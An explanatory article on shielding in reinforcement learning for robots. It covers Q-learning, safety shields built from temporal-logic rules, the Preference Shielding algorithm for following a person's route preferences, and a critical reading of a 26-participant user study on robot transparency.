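# Shielding robots that learn by reinforcement: putting people's preferences and constraints into the learning loop

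## How a robot learns by reward and how a shield limits it

In reinforcement learning (RL), a machine learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. It suits tasks that nobody can write out move by move, and engineers use it to teach robots to walk, grasp and navigate. A shield sits between the learner and the world and limits or replaces the learner's actions according to a stated rule. Computer scientists devised shields so that a robot could keep experimenting without driving into a wall or a person. A shield can also make a robot follow a particular person's preferences, for example that a delivery robot take one corridor rather than another, keep two metres away, or stay out of a bedroom. These preferences may have nothing to do with harm, and some suit a shield much better than others.

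### Learning from reward

For example, a small robot might carry parcels from an office mail room to people's desks, on a floor divided into squares. The state is whatever matters for the next move, such as which square the robot occupies, whether it is carrying a parcel, and perhaps where people are standing. The actions are to step north, south, east or west, or to wait. After each action, the robot is in a new state and receives a number called a reward, which might be 10 for a delivery and 0 for everything else.

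Researchers write this down as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward for each such transition. "Markov" names a simplifying assumption, which the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes as the absence of memory: what happens next depends on the current state and not on how the robot got there. A policy is the rule by which the robot picks an action in each state. The robot's objective is the policy with the highest expected return, and the return is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

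R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a delivery on the third move has a return of 10 × 0.9² = 8.1, and a delivery on the fifth has 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6. So this robot will learn to take short routes, although its reward has no term for speed.

The robot does not have the probabilities in advance and cannot simply calculate the best policy. Q-learning, a method from 1989, gets round this with a table that holds one Q-value for each pair of state and action. A Q-value is the learner's current estimate of the total future reward from taking that action in that state. After every move the learner corrects the entry for the move it has just made:

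Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a new one. The new estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action from s′.

Suppose all entries start at 0, α is 0.5, and the robot travels east along a corridor to a desk. On the first delivery, the last step earns 10, so its entry rises to 0.5 × 10 = 5. The step before it earns nothing and leads to a square whose entries are all still 0, so its entry stays at 0. On the second delivery, that earlier step leads to a square with an entry of 5, so its entry becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25, while the entry for the last step rises to 7.5. After the third delivery, the two entries are 4.5 and 8.75, and with more deliveries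 they approach 9 and 10. The reward at the desk spreads backwards through the table in this way until a robot that always takes the highest entry can find its way from the mail room. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows the same process in a one-dimensional grid with the same discount.

But a robot that always took the highest entry from the start would tend to settle on the first route that worked, so it has to try others now and then. The simplest method is ε-greedy exploration, in which the robot takes the best-known action with probability 1 − ε and a random one with probability ε. At ε = 0.1, the delivery robot picks at random about once in ten moves. Sutton and Barto explain in their standard textbook that *Q-learning* is sure to converge on the right Q-values only if every pair of state and action keeps receiving updates, so the robot has to keep trying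 moves that look bad.

The same textbook illustrates the effect of random exploration with a small example. A learner must cross a grid along the top of a cliff. Each step earns a reward of −1, and stepping over the edge earns −100 and returns the learner to the start. Q-learning finds the values of the best route, which runs along the edge, but the learner still sometimes falls off because one move in ten is random (ε = 0.1). A related method called Sarsa, which takes the random moves into account when it estimates values, learns a longer path away from the edge and collects more reward during training. Because the Q-learner's estimates are correct, its falls come from exploration alone and would stop only if ε shrank towards zero.

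People who share an office with an exploring robot see it turn round for no visible reason, stop in a doorway, or head towards them and then away, and do something else the next day. Some evidence suggests that people dislike this, though the robots studied were not using ε-greedy exploration. In *Safe Spot* (2024), a study of people meeting a four-legged robot, some participants said that sudden and inconsistent movements made the robot unpredictable and made them feel less safe. One mentioned that it sometimes kept walking and sometimes stopped. An earlier experiment, *Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), compared a robot that adapted quickly in order to explore its own sensor readings with one that only reacted. Participants preferred the reactive robot, and the researchers concluded that fast adaptation had made the other too unpredictable. The reactive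 robot also approached the edge of the table less often, which made it easier to look after, so unpredictability may not fully explain the preference.

Robots now do some of their learning on the job, so some of their failed attempts happen there too. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) describes a fleet of 16 two-armed robots that improved a shared policy across eight real tasks, including restocking groceries. The training used a method derived from Q-learning and drew on both the robots' own attempts and human interventions. The policy reached an average success rate of 95%.

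### From a rule to a list of allowed actions

Penalizing unwanted actions in the reward is a partial remedy, because the robot receives the penalty only after it has acted. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) add that even a robot that has stopped exploring is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) worked out before any learning starts which actions could lead to a broken rule, and had a shield withhold those actions from the first trial onwards. The idea of attaching a shield to a running system was already two years old, and they adapted it to systems that learn.

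The rule has to be exact, so they first write it in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not": X for "at the next step", G for "always", F for "eventually" and U for "until". If the office has a quiet room, "never enter the quiet room" becomes G ¬quiet. "After ringing a doorbell, wait for two steps" becomes G(ring → X wait ∧ XX wait).

The method accepts only a safety specification, meaning a rule whose every violation shows up after finitely many steps and cannot be repaired by anything that follows. For example, a robot that enters the quiet room on its twelfth move has broken the rule for good. "Eventually visit every desk" is not a safety specification, because a robot that has not yet visited every desk may still do so. Alechina and Logan's lecture slides, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, give a convenient test in which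 a formula qualifies if it uses only X, G, "and" and "or", with "not" applied only to basic facts.

Software then translates the formula into a safety automaton, a simple machine that reads events one at a time and enters an error state as soon as an event breaks the rule. For the quiet-room rule, the automaton needs one state besides the error state. For the doorbell rule, it needs a few more because it must count the remaining steps of waiting. This small memory lets a shield enforce rules that depend on earlier events, which can't be determined from the robot's current square alone. However, Alechina and Logan note that both the automaton and the shield can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

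The second ingredient is a coarse model of the world, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction. It covers only what matters for the rule. For the quiet room, the model needs the robot's position and the possible results of each move, but it can ignore the parcel, the destination and the reward. It includes what may happen but not how likely it is. The model must be conservative, meaning that it includes everything that can happen in the real world, though it may also include events that never occur.

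The automaton and the model together define a two-player game between the robot and its environment. The robot picks actions, and the environment picks any observation that the model permits, such as a wheel slipping or a colleague stepping out of a door. The robot wins if the play never reaches a state that breaks the rule. Treating the environment as an opponent covers the worst case without requiring an estimate of how likely it is.

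To solve the game, the algorithm starts with all the states that satisfy the rule and deletes any from which the robot cannot guarantee that its next state will also be in the set. Each deletion can leave other states without that guarantee, so the algorithm repeats the pass until there is nothing left to delete. The remaining states form the winning region, the set of states from which the robot can always keep to the rule, whatever the environment does. Alechina and Logan solve a small example by hand, which is easy to adapt to the office. Let state 0 be the dry corridor, state 1 a sloping, polished strip of floor outside the quiet room, and state 2 the quiet room itself. The robot can stay or go. States 0 and 1 satisfy the rule, so the algorithm starts with both. On the strip, the robot may slide into the quiet room whichever action it takes, so the algorithm deletes state 1. On the next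 pass, it keeps state 0 because the robot can remain there by staying, so the winning region contains only state 0.

In each state of the winning region, the shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to keep the robot in that region. In the example, it allows "stay" and forbids "go", even though going would only put the robot on the strip, where it would not yet have broken any rule.

A shield differs from a simple check on the next move because it plans ahead in this way. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car that is heading for a cliff and has to brake long before it reaches the edge. Könighofer and colleagues use a delivery drone in a wind that may push it towards a building. Their algorithm first marks the cells from which a single gust could cause a crash however the drone steers. It then marks the cells from which the wind could force the drone into those already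 marked, and repeats this step back to cells three steps from the wall.

### Before or after the choice

A shield can act at two points in the learning loop. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of allowed actions before it chooses. The delivery robot in front of the quiet room might receive "north, south, wait", and it then explores by picking randomly among those three. In effect, the robot learns in an MDP without the forbidden moves. A post-posed shield checks the action after the learner has chosen it and replaces it if necessary. If the robot picks "east, into the room", the shield sends a different command to the wheels. Recent papers often call the two types pre-shields and post-shields. The shorter version that Alshiekh and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2018 describes only the post-posed shield.

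The choice between a preemptive and a post-posed shield is largely practical. A preemptive shield needs a learning algorithm that can take a list of permitted actions as input. Könighofer and colleagues report that several common algorithms have versions that can, and that adding a preemptive shield to an algorithm without such a version can be hard. A post-posed shield works with almost any robot, including one that has finished learning and follows a fixed policy, because the learner needs no information about the shield. But when the shield replaces an action, someone has to decide which action the learner should credit with the reward, and that decision affects what it learns.

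In the basic construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, the post-posed shield replaces an unsafe action with an "arbitrary but fixed" safe one, so a robot that selected east might be sent south only because of the order in which a programmer listed the moves. They therefore propose that the learner give the shield a ranked list of actions, such as "east, north, wait". The shield executes the first action on the list that the rule allows, which is north if east is forbidden, and goes outside the list only if everything on it is forbidden.

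In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) present software that lets the user supply a function to pick the replacement action from among the safe ones. Pranger and Könighofer suggest picking a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the one with the highest Q-value. A function that encoded a person's wishes would also work.

In either position, a shield built from the quiet-room rule blocks only the moves that risk breaking that rule. The robot can still make any other random move, such as turning in circles in the corridor.

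### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate their method with a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second while the inlet valve is open, and nothing flows in while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way that is unknown to the learner. The learner has to find the way to run the tank that uses the least energy.

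The rule has two parts. The tank must neither run dry nor overflow, and whenever the valve opens or closes it must keep its new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. In LTL:

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)

The third clause requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more steps, and the fourth likewise requires a valve that has just opened to stay open for two more.

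Once the valve opens, it cannot be closed for three seconds. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in each second and nothing flows out. If the valve opens when the tank holds 93 litres, the level could reach 93 + 3 × 2 = 99, which the rule permits. If it opens at 94, the level could reach 100, which the rule forbids. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. This limit is not written in the formula but follows from the game, given the three seconds the valve must stay open and the fastest possible inflow.

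The shield also restricts the valve when the tank is nearly empty. Closing the valve stops the inflow for three seconds, during which the tank may lose 3 litres. A tank holding only 3 litres could run dry, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that closing the valve at level 3 might well be safe if nobody drew any water. The shield still forbids it because, under the model, people could draw enough water to empty the tank.

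The game has 602 states. The model divides the tank into 100 one-litre bands and the automaton for the rule has six states, which makes 600 combinations. The other two are an error state and a state for tank behaviour that the model excludes. Computing the shield took less than a second.

### What the guarantee covers

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are correct and minimally interfering. A shield is correct if it always leaves at least one action available and if everything that the learner, the shield and the world can produce together satisfies the rule. It is minimally interfering if it forbids an action only when necessary.

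The proof of the second property makes "has to" precise. If the shield forbids an action, the environment in the game has a way to force a violation after it, and because the rule is a safety specification, that violation comes within a finite number of steps. One can then construct a world that agrees with the model and with everything the robot has observed so far, and in which every event the model permits has a positive probability. In that world, the action has a positive probability of leading to a violation, whatever the learner does afterwards. A shield that relies only on the model cannot rule out that the robot is in that world.

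Both properties are relative to the model. If the tank's real inflow never exceeded 1 litre a second, opening the valve at 96 would be harmless, since 96 + 3 = 99, yet a shield built for 2 litres a second would still forbid it and still count as minimally interfering. If the real inflow could reach 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 might bring the tank to 102, and the shield would allow this overflow while remaining correct in the sense of the proof. The construction even counts any departure from the model as a win for the robot, on the grounds that the shield only has to work in worlds that fit the model. Alechina and Logan call this a debatable choice. Könighofer and colleagues give an everyday example: a shield can keep a robot out of any state labelled "collision", but it cannot make a camera recognise the object in front of it.

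Models also take work to build. Pranger and Könighofer observe that shielding has seen little use in RL so far, which they attribute to the lack of convenient software and the effort of modelling. Their package mostly solves the software problem, but it generates models automatically only for a family of grid worlds. For anything else, the user still has to supply a model.

Minimal interference also depends on the rule being absolute, and many reasonable rules are not. A resident might accept, for example, that the robot occasionally enters the quiet room by mistake. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that once a rule tolerates some probability of a bad outcome, no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every compliant policy alone. Suppose chance sends the robot down corridor A or corridor B with equal probability, each corridor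 has a shortcut through the quiet room, and the rule allows at most a 50% chance of entering that room. A robot that takes the shortcut in only one corridor complies, but a robot that takes it in both enters the room every time and breaks the rule. The shield observes only the current trip, so when the robot is in corridor A, the shield has no information about what it would have done in B. To guarantee the limit, the shield must block at least one shortcut, and this interferes with a robot that takes only that shortcut and therefore complies.

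Absolute rules avoid this difficulty, but they can reduce the reward a robot earns. In one of Könighofer and colleagues' simulations, a drone delivers a package, and a gust has a 5% chance of displacing it in each cell. With a shield that allowed no risk of a crash, the drone learned to fly all the way round a building. When the shield allowed a 3% or 5% risk over the next 20 steps, the drone flew between the buildings and earned more reward.

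### Three places for a preference

Alshiekh and colleagues use a route planner for a self-driving car to show which requirements belong in the shield and which to leave to the learning algorithm. Staying in the correct lane, stopping at red lights and obeying the speed limit belong in the shield because they are known in advance and easy to state. The learning algorithm handles the "personal preferences of the human driver", such as arriving quickly while driving smoothly, along with the other considerations they describe as more subtle.

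Shielding does not require that division. "Safety" in "safety specification" describes the form of a rule, and a rule of that form can be about anything. Some of their own examples go beyond preventing harm. The three-second rule protects a valve from wear. In an experiment with the video game *Seaquest*, one of the two rules stopped a submarine from surfacing while it had plenty of oxygen and had not yet picked up any divers. That rule is closer to advice on how to play than a safety rule. Later systems go further and put some of people's preferences into the shield.

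There are three places to add a preference to a learning robot, and each has a different effect. Suppose someone who works in the quiet room would rather the robot did not drive past the door. The short route to the desk takes three moves and passes the door on the first move, while the detour takes five moves.

One place to put the wish that the robot avoid the door is the reward. The short route is worth 8.1 and the detour about 6.6. A penalty of 1 for passing the door lowers the short route to 7.1, and the robot still takes it. A penalty of 2 lowers it to 6.1, and the robot learns to go round. But if someone moves a cabinet and the detour grows to seven moves, worth 5.3, the robot goes back to passing the door. Somebody has to set the penalty, and the robot will pass the door whenever avoiding it would lose more reward than the penalty takes away. It also passes the door during exploration,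 however large the penalty. This arrangement suits a soft preference, which the robot should follow only when the loss of reward is acceptable, provided that someone can find the right penalty.

The preference can instead be a hard constraint, which the robot must satisfy no matter how much reward it loses. "Never pass the door" is a safety specification, and a shield can enforce it from the first day, including while the robot explores. The robot will then take the detour however long it gets. If the cabinet blocks the detour completely, the robot can still satisfy the rule by waiting in the corridor forever, but it will never deliver the parcel.

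The last place to put a preference is in a rule for choosing among acceptable actions. The shield or the learner first determines which actions are acceptable, and the preference then picks one of them. For example, if north and east are both acceptable, the robot goes north. Such a rule can never leave the robot without a move, because it only selects from the moves available. It is weaker than a constraint, because it has no effect when only one action is acceptable. Its effect also depends on what counts as acceptable and where the rule sits in the loop. If every action the safety rule allows is acceptable, the preference may lead the robot far out of its way. If an action must also be nearly as good as the best one for the delivery, the robot will seldom lose much time but will often drive past the door. A preference that only picks the replacement action in a post-posed shield applies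 only when the learner proposes something forbidden, so a robot that rarely does so will rarely act on the preference.

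## A preferred route through a grid: the Preference Shielding algorithm

A shield can also replace a safe move proposed by the learner with one that a person prefers. Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations*, built a post-posed shield that does this. It first makes sure that the robot's next move is safe, then replaces it with the move the person prefers, provided that the learner rates the preferred move at least as highly. The researchers call the method Preference Shielding in the journal version, *What is behind the curtain?* (2025).

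The researchers wanted people to be able to understand a robot while it was still learning, and expected that a robot would be easier to understand if it followed a person's own wishes. Other ways of teaching a robot what someone wants require more from that person. In interactive reinforcement learning, people give the robot feedback throughout its training. In inverse reinforcement learning, the robot works out a reward from many demonstrations. With Preference Shielding, the person picks a preference once, before learning starts.

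### From a route to one action per square

The robot uses Q-learning to learn how to cross a grid. It can move up, down, left or right, and every square has a reward. A person places the obstacles, chooses the goal, and selects one of four preferences: go round obstacles clockwise, go round them anti-clockwise, keep towards the north of the map, or keep towards the south.

These are preferences about whole routes, but the algorithm needs a single preferred action for each state. Angelopoulos and colleagues write that the shield estimates this action from the person's preference, but they do not give the rule. For "north", the obvious rule is "up" in every square, and for "south" it is "down". For "clockwise", the action depends on where the robot is relative to the obstacle. The robot has to go up when it is to the left of the obstacle, right when it is above it, down when it is to the right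 of it, and left when it is below it. For "anti-clockwise", each direction is reversed.

Even this small translation leaves decisions to the programmer. A square far from any obstacle has no clockwise direction, while a square between two obstacles has two, "down" because it is to the right of one obstacle and "up" because it is to the left of the other.

A list with one action per square also gives the robot the same preferred action however it reached the square, so the list cannot express "come back by a different corridor". A programmer could add memory by making "on the way back" part of the state, much as the safety automaton for the doorbell rule could count the steps since the last ring.

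### The algorithm, line by line

Call the robot's current state s, the learner's proposed action a and the person's preferred action p. At each step:

1. The shield receives the proposal a.
2. It lists the safe actions, meaning those that do not lead to an unsafe state.
3. If a is not on the list, the shield draws a safe action at random. Call the result b. If a is safe, b is simply a.
4. If p is safe and Q(s, p) ≥ Q(s, b), the robot executes p. Otherwise it executes b.
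5. If the executed action differs from a, the robot explains why.

The safety check in line 2 looks one move ahead, which is enough in a grid with fixed obstacles because a robot next to an obstacle can always turn away. To keep a robot off the polished strip outside the quiet room, the shield would have to look further ahead, which Alshiekh and colleagues do by solving a game.

Shields usually replace an unsafe action with a random safe one, as line 3 does, or with a fixed fallback. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) point out that this ignores how the replacement affects the rest of the task. Their own shield checks whether the robot's policy is safe for the next several moves. If it is not, the shield copies the Q-values of nearby states, simulates moves with the safety rule in force, updates the copy, and picks an action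 from it. In their grid experiments, looking only a few moves ahead could be enough to find the best path. Choosing the allowed action with the highest Q-value takes much less computation. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this method, and Pranger and Könighofer also suggest it.

The method departs from ordinary shielding in line 4. A shield normally leaves every safe choice alone, but this one overrides some of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues included the Q-value test to limit how often this happens, so that the preference would not constrain the learning too much.

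The explanation in line 5 is contrastive. It compares the action taken with one not taken, in the form "the robot selected x because if it had selected y …". According to the text of the 2023 paper, the robot explains itself both when it takes a preferred action instead of the proposed one and when it cannot take the preferred action. The printed algorithm covers only part of the second case. If the learner proposes "right" and the shield rejects the preferred "up" because its Q-value is too low, the robot executes "right". Because this matches the proposal, line 5 produces no explanation for the person who asked for "up". Line 5 would cover this case if it compared the executed action with the preferred action p as well as with the proposed action a.

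The shield stays on after training. The Q-table records which moves earn reward but not the preference, so without the shield the robot would go back to breaking ties without regard to the preference.

### One square, five cases

Suppose the robot is in a square where the Q-values are 4.1 for up, 4.1 for right and 2.0 for down, and moving left leads into an obstacle. The person has chosen "north", so the preferred action is up. The table shows what the algorithm does with these invented numbers and with some variations.

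| Q-values of the safe actions | Learner proposes | Robot executes | Explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| up 4.1, right 4.1, down 2.0 | right (tied for best) | up | yes |
| up 4.0, right 4.1, down 2.0 | right (best) | right | no |
| up 4.1, right 4.1, down 2.0 | down (exploring) | up | yes |
| up 4.0, right 4.1, down 2.0 | left (unsafe) | up two times in three, right one time in three | yes |
| all 0 | anything | up | yes, unless the proposal was up |

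In the first case, up and right are equally good and the learner picks right, so the shield follows the preference and sends the robot up. In the second, the value of up is 0.1 lower, so the shield does not follow the preference. In the third, the learner proposes down as an exploratory move, but up is worth more than down, so the shield sends the robot up.

The fourth case combines both kinds of replacement. The shield rejects left and draws one of the three safe actions at random. If it draws up, the robot goes up. If it draws down, the preference replaces down with up, since 4.0 is more than 2.0. If it draws right, the robot goes right, since 4.0 is less than 4.1. If the shield always chose the best safe action, the robot would go right every time, so the random draw gives the preference more influence.

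In the last case the robot has learned nothing yet, so all the entries are equal and the preferred action passes the test whichever action the learner proposes.

### Why the preference wins only ties

Line 4 implies, though Angelopoulos and colleagues do not state it, that when the learner proposes its best-rated action and that action is safe, the preference can only break ties. The preferred action p replaces the proposed action a only if Q(s, p) is at least Q(s, a). Since no action has a higher Q-value than a, this can happen only if the two values are equal.

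The person's preference has more influence when the proposed action is not the one the learner rates highest, as in exploration or after a random substitution, and when the learner cannot yet tell the actions apart. Both situations are most common early in training. As the robot learns and explores less, the preference comes to matter only where the learner still rates actions equally.

The square above shows how much a small difference in Q-values matters. Suppose the robot explores on one move in ten, choosing among the four directions with equal probability, and the Q-value of left is too low for a greedy choice. When up and right are tied at 4.1, the robot goes up on every visit. If up is at 4.0 instead, the robot goes up on only one visit in fifteen, compared with one in thirty under the safety check alone. The person's preference is the same in both cases, and the Q-value of up is only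 0.1 lower in the second.

In many grids, following the preference would not lengthen the route. If the goal lies to the north-east and nothing is in the way, up and right both begin a shortest route, so their true values are equal. A step off the shortest route adds two moves, one away and one back. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward only at the goal, that would lower a value of 4.1 to about 3.3. A gap as small as 0.1 would therefore be a sign of unfinished learning, because the robot has updated one entry more often than the other. The shield would then be overriding the preference because of an estimation error.

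The usual remedy is to allow a margin. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes learners that rank several objectives by priority. Such a learner finds the actions that come within a set tolerance of the best for the first objective, then picks the one among them that is best for the second. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) includes a selection rule of this kind in a system for robots and other agents that must follow social and legal norms. With a margin of 0.2, the robot in the example would go up at 4.0 as well as at 4.1.

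With this margin, the robot may give up as much as 0.2 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, those losses can add up to 2 over a whole route, ten times the margin. But someone can at least choose the margin, whereas Preference Shielding fixes it at zero.

The lexicographic method also keeps separate Q-values for each objective, so it can plan for the second objective. For instance, it can learn that a step to the right leads to a long northern corridor later, whereas Preference Shielding checks only whether the next step is up.

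### Which preferences sped up learning

Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the robot's accumulated reward under each preference with that of an unshielded learner. With "north" and "clockwise", the robot gathered reward faster than the unshielded learner, which collected more negative rewards at the start. With "south" and "anti-clockwise", it gathered reward more slowly. The researchers explain that the first two preferences agreed with the goal and steered the robot away from early mistakes, while the other two pushed it towards paths that did not lead directly to the goal.

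The preference "north" is faster than "south" here because the goal lies north of the start. Suppose the goal is three squares above the start with a clear path between them. On the first attempt all the Q-values are zero, so a robot with the preference "north" goes up three times and arrives, while a robot with the preference "south" sets off in the opposite direction and has to come back. If the goal were at the bottom of the map, the two curves would probably change places. Likewise, the faster of "clockwise" and "anti-clockwise" is whichever takes the robot round the obstacle on the shorter side.

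The position of the goal also determines how much the preference affects the robot's route once it has learned the grid. If the goal is to the north-east, going up first adds no moves, so the preference can still decide between equally short routes. If the goal is to the south, going up always adds two moves, and a robot with accurate Q-values will not do it. The robot therefore follows a preference most reliably when it fits a route the robot could have taken anyway.

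One weakness of the comparison is that the shielded robots had both the safety check and a preference, while the unshielded learner had neither. Some of the advantage of "north" and "clockwise" may come from avoiding obstacles, which could also explain the absence of negative rewards. Testing a robot with the safety check but no preference would have separated the two effects. The gap between "north" and "south" is better evidence, because both robots had the safety check and differed only in their preference. However, the researchers do not report how many training runs the curves are based on, so it is hard to judge how large a gap chance could produce.

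The researchers accept slower learning under some preferences because they also want a robot that people can understand. In 2023, they left it to later work to determine when faster learning makes up for the shield's extra computation.

### Can the robot always decline?

Angelopoulos and colleagues raise a more serious worry, that the robot might never find the best route. A shield restricts what the robot tries, so the robot may miss actions that a good policy needs and settle on a worse one. They answer that Preference Shielding is more flexible because the shield always supplies another action when the preferred one is not feasible, so the robot "can still find a policy even if it does not adhere to human preferences".

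This keeps the robot from getting stuck when its preferred action is blocked, as it might under an absolute rule. But the policy it finds may not be the best one. To decline a preference for a good reason, the robot must first learn that another action is better. It can learn this only by trying that action, which the shield can prevent.

For example, the office delivery robot reaches a fork where it can take the short route past the quiet room, worth 8.1, or the detour, worth about 6.6. The person prefers the detour, and the shield is on from the first day. Both entries start at zero, so the shield sends the robot along the detour. After some deliveries, the detour's entry approaches 6.6, while the short route's entry is still zero because the robot has never taken it. Whenever the learner selects the short route to explore, the shield compares 6.6 with 0 and sends the robot along the detour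 again, so the robot never learns that the short route is worth 8.1.

If the robot had learned both routes before anyone switched the shield on, the test would compare 6.6 with 8.1, and the robot would drive past the door on almost every trip. The tie-breaker would then have almost no effect, although it works like a hard constraint in the first case with the same office, preference and algorithm.

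The 2023 paper does not specify which action's Q-value the learner updates after a replacement, and the example assumes that it updates the executed action's. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways of updating the proposed action as well, but neither helps here. If the learner also credits the short route with the detour's reward, the short route's Q-value rises to 6.6 at most, which is a tie, and ties are resolved in favor of the preference. If the learner penalizes the rejected proposal, that Q-value falls below zero.

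With other goals the same mechanism can do more harm. If a robot has the preference "north", a goal far to the south, and no reward or penalty before it arrives, all the Q-values stay at zero and the shield sends the robot north whenever that is safe. Where an obstacle or the edge of the grid blocks the way north, the learner may choose freely and might move one square south. But the square it just left is free, so the shield sends it back north. The robot can never take two steps south in a row, so it never reaches the goal.

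A small penalty for each move would free the robot. After one try, the entry for "up" would drop below zero while the untried actions stayed at zero, so the shield would let the learner's own choice stand. The grid in the 2023 experiment contained some penalties, since the unshielded learner collected negative rewards. These penalties may be why the robot made progress even with the preference "south". But penalties do not remove the problem at the fork. If the detour reaches a positive value while the entry for the short route is still zero or below, the shield blocks the short route from then on.

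The existing proofs don't help either, because the convergence argument of Alshiekh and colleagues applies only when the replacement rule stays constant, and here the rule changes whenever the Q-values do.

One fix would be to apply the preference only to the learner's greedy choices and allow any safe exploratory move. The robot would then keep trying every safe action, and the preference would only break ties. But a robot that explores on one move in ten would ignore the person's wishes on many of those moves, and the shield was meant to stop a learning robot from making moves that people do not understand.

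## How 26 people judged a robot that followed their preference

To find out whether Preference Shielding makes a learning robot easier to understand, Angelopoulos and colleagues had 26 people watch a robot learn to cross the grid at the University of Naples Federico II. Each person saw four versions of the robot in random order and rated every one:

- "Preference only" followed the participant's preference and explained nothing.
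- "Explanations only" ignored the preference and explained its actions.
- "Both" followed the preference and explained its actions.
- The plain learner did neither.

The participants were between 18 and 49 years old, with an average age of about 26, and a little over half had interacted with a robot before. The session took 20 to 30 minutes, including the questionnaires. Participants stated a preference for every version, including the plain learner, which ignored it. A comparison with the plain learner therefore measures the effect of ignoring a stated preference as well as the effect of following one.

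The researchers split transparency into three parts and asked participants one question about each, with answers from 1 to 7. The parts were legibility (how well participants understood why the robot moved as it did), predictability (how well they understood what it would do next) and expectability (how far it behaved as they expected). Three more questions covered how safe and how comfortable participants would feel with the robot in future, and how reliable they would find it. Participants also filled in the 16-item Human-Robot Interaction Evaluation Scale (HRIES), which covers how sociable, how alive, how capable of acting on its own and how disturbing a robot seems.

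Angelopoulos and colleagues hypothesized that explanations alone would make the robot more transparent than the plain learner, that preferences would make it more transparent than either version that ignored them, and that combining the two would make it the most transparent.

### The ratings

The researchers compared the versions in pairs using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test ranks the differences between each participant's two ratings by size and checks whether the ranks favour one version. A larger z means a more lopsided result, and p is the probability of a result at least that lopsided if the versions did not affect the ratings. The table gives z without its sign, followed by p, for the comparisons the paper reports as significant. "Transparency" is a weighted sum of the first three ratings.

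| | Both vs plain learner | Both vs explanations only | Both vs preference only | Preference only vs explanations only | Preference only vs plain learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility | 2.91, .004 | 3.20, .001 | – | 2.38, .017 | – |
| Predictability | 2.61, .009 | 3.02, .002 | – | – | – |
| Expectability | 3.02, .003 | 3.05, .002 | 2.08, .037 | – | – |
| Transparency | 3.14, .002 | 3.40, <.001 | 2.09, .036 | 2.18, .030 | – |
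| Safety | 3.02, .003 | 3.07, .002 | 2.69, .007 | – | – |
| Comfort | 3.37, <.001 | 2.81, .005 | 2.07, .039 | – | 2.10, .036 |
| Reliability | 2.32, .020 | – | – | – | – |

The results did not support the first hypothesis. The paper reports no difference on any of the seven measures between the robot that only explained itself and the plain learner, so the table has no column for that pair. The researchers consider the second hypothesis partly supported. The results supported the third, since people rated the robot that followed the preference and explained itself above each of the others on overall transparency, safety and comfort.

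That partial support comes entirely from the comparison with the explanations-only robot. The abstract correctly reports that preferences improved legibility "with respect to providing only Explanations". But anyone deciding whether to add a preference shield to a learning robot would want to compare it with the same robot without one. In that comparison, the paper reports no difference in legibility, predictability, expectability or the combined score. The two versions differed only in comfort and, on the HRIES, in how alive the robot seemed (p = .023). In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, Angelopoulos and colleagues again compare legibility only with that of the explanations-only robot.

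The lack of a difference in expectability is surprising, because a person who asks for "north" and sees the robot go north should find its behavior expected. Perhaps the robots that followed a preference looked much like the one that ignored it. The shield can choose the preferred move only when it ties with the learner's best-rated move, and a robot whose goal lies to the north will mostly go north anyway. The paper does not report which preferences people chose or how often the shield changed a move.

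### Explanations from a robot that ignored the request

The explanations-only robot also scored lower on the HRIES sociability scale than all three other versions (p < .001 for each comparison), including the plain learner, which didn't follow people's preferences either but gave no explanations.

Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest that participants felt disregarded because they had told the robot what they wanted and it gave reasons for doing something else. A silent robot may have set more consistent expectations. The researchers add that the explaining robot seemed more autonomous, which may have conflicted with its lack of response to people's wishes. This last explanation has less support than the rest, because the only difference in agency reported in the results section is between the robot with both features and the plain learner.

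The idea that people felt disregarded fits the sociability scores, but nobody asked the participants whether they were annoyed. Adding a group who never stated a preference would help to settle this. If explanations raised transparency in that group, the ignored request would be the likely cause.

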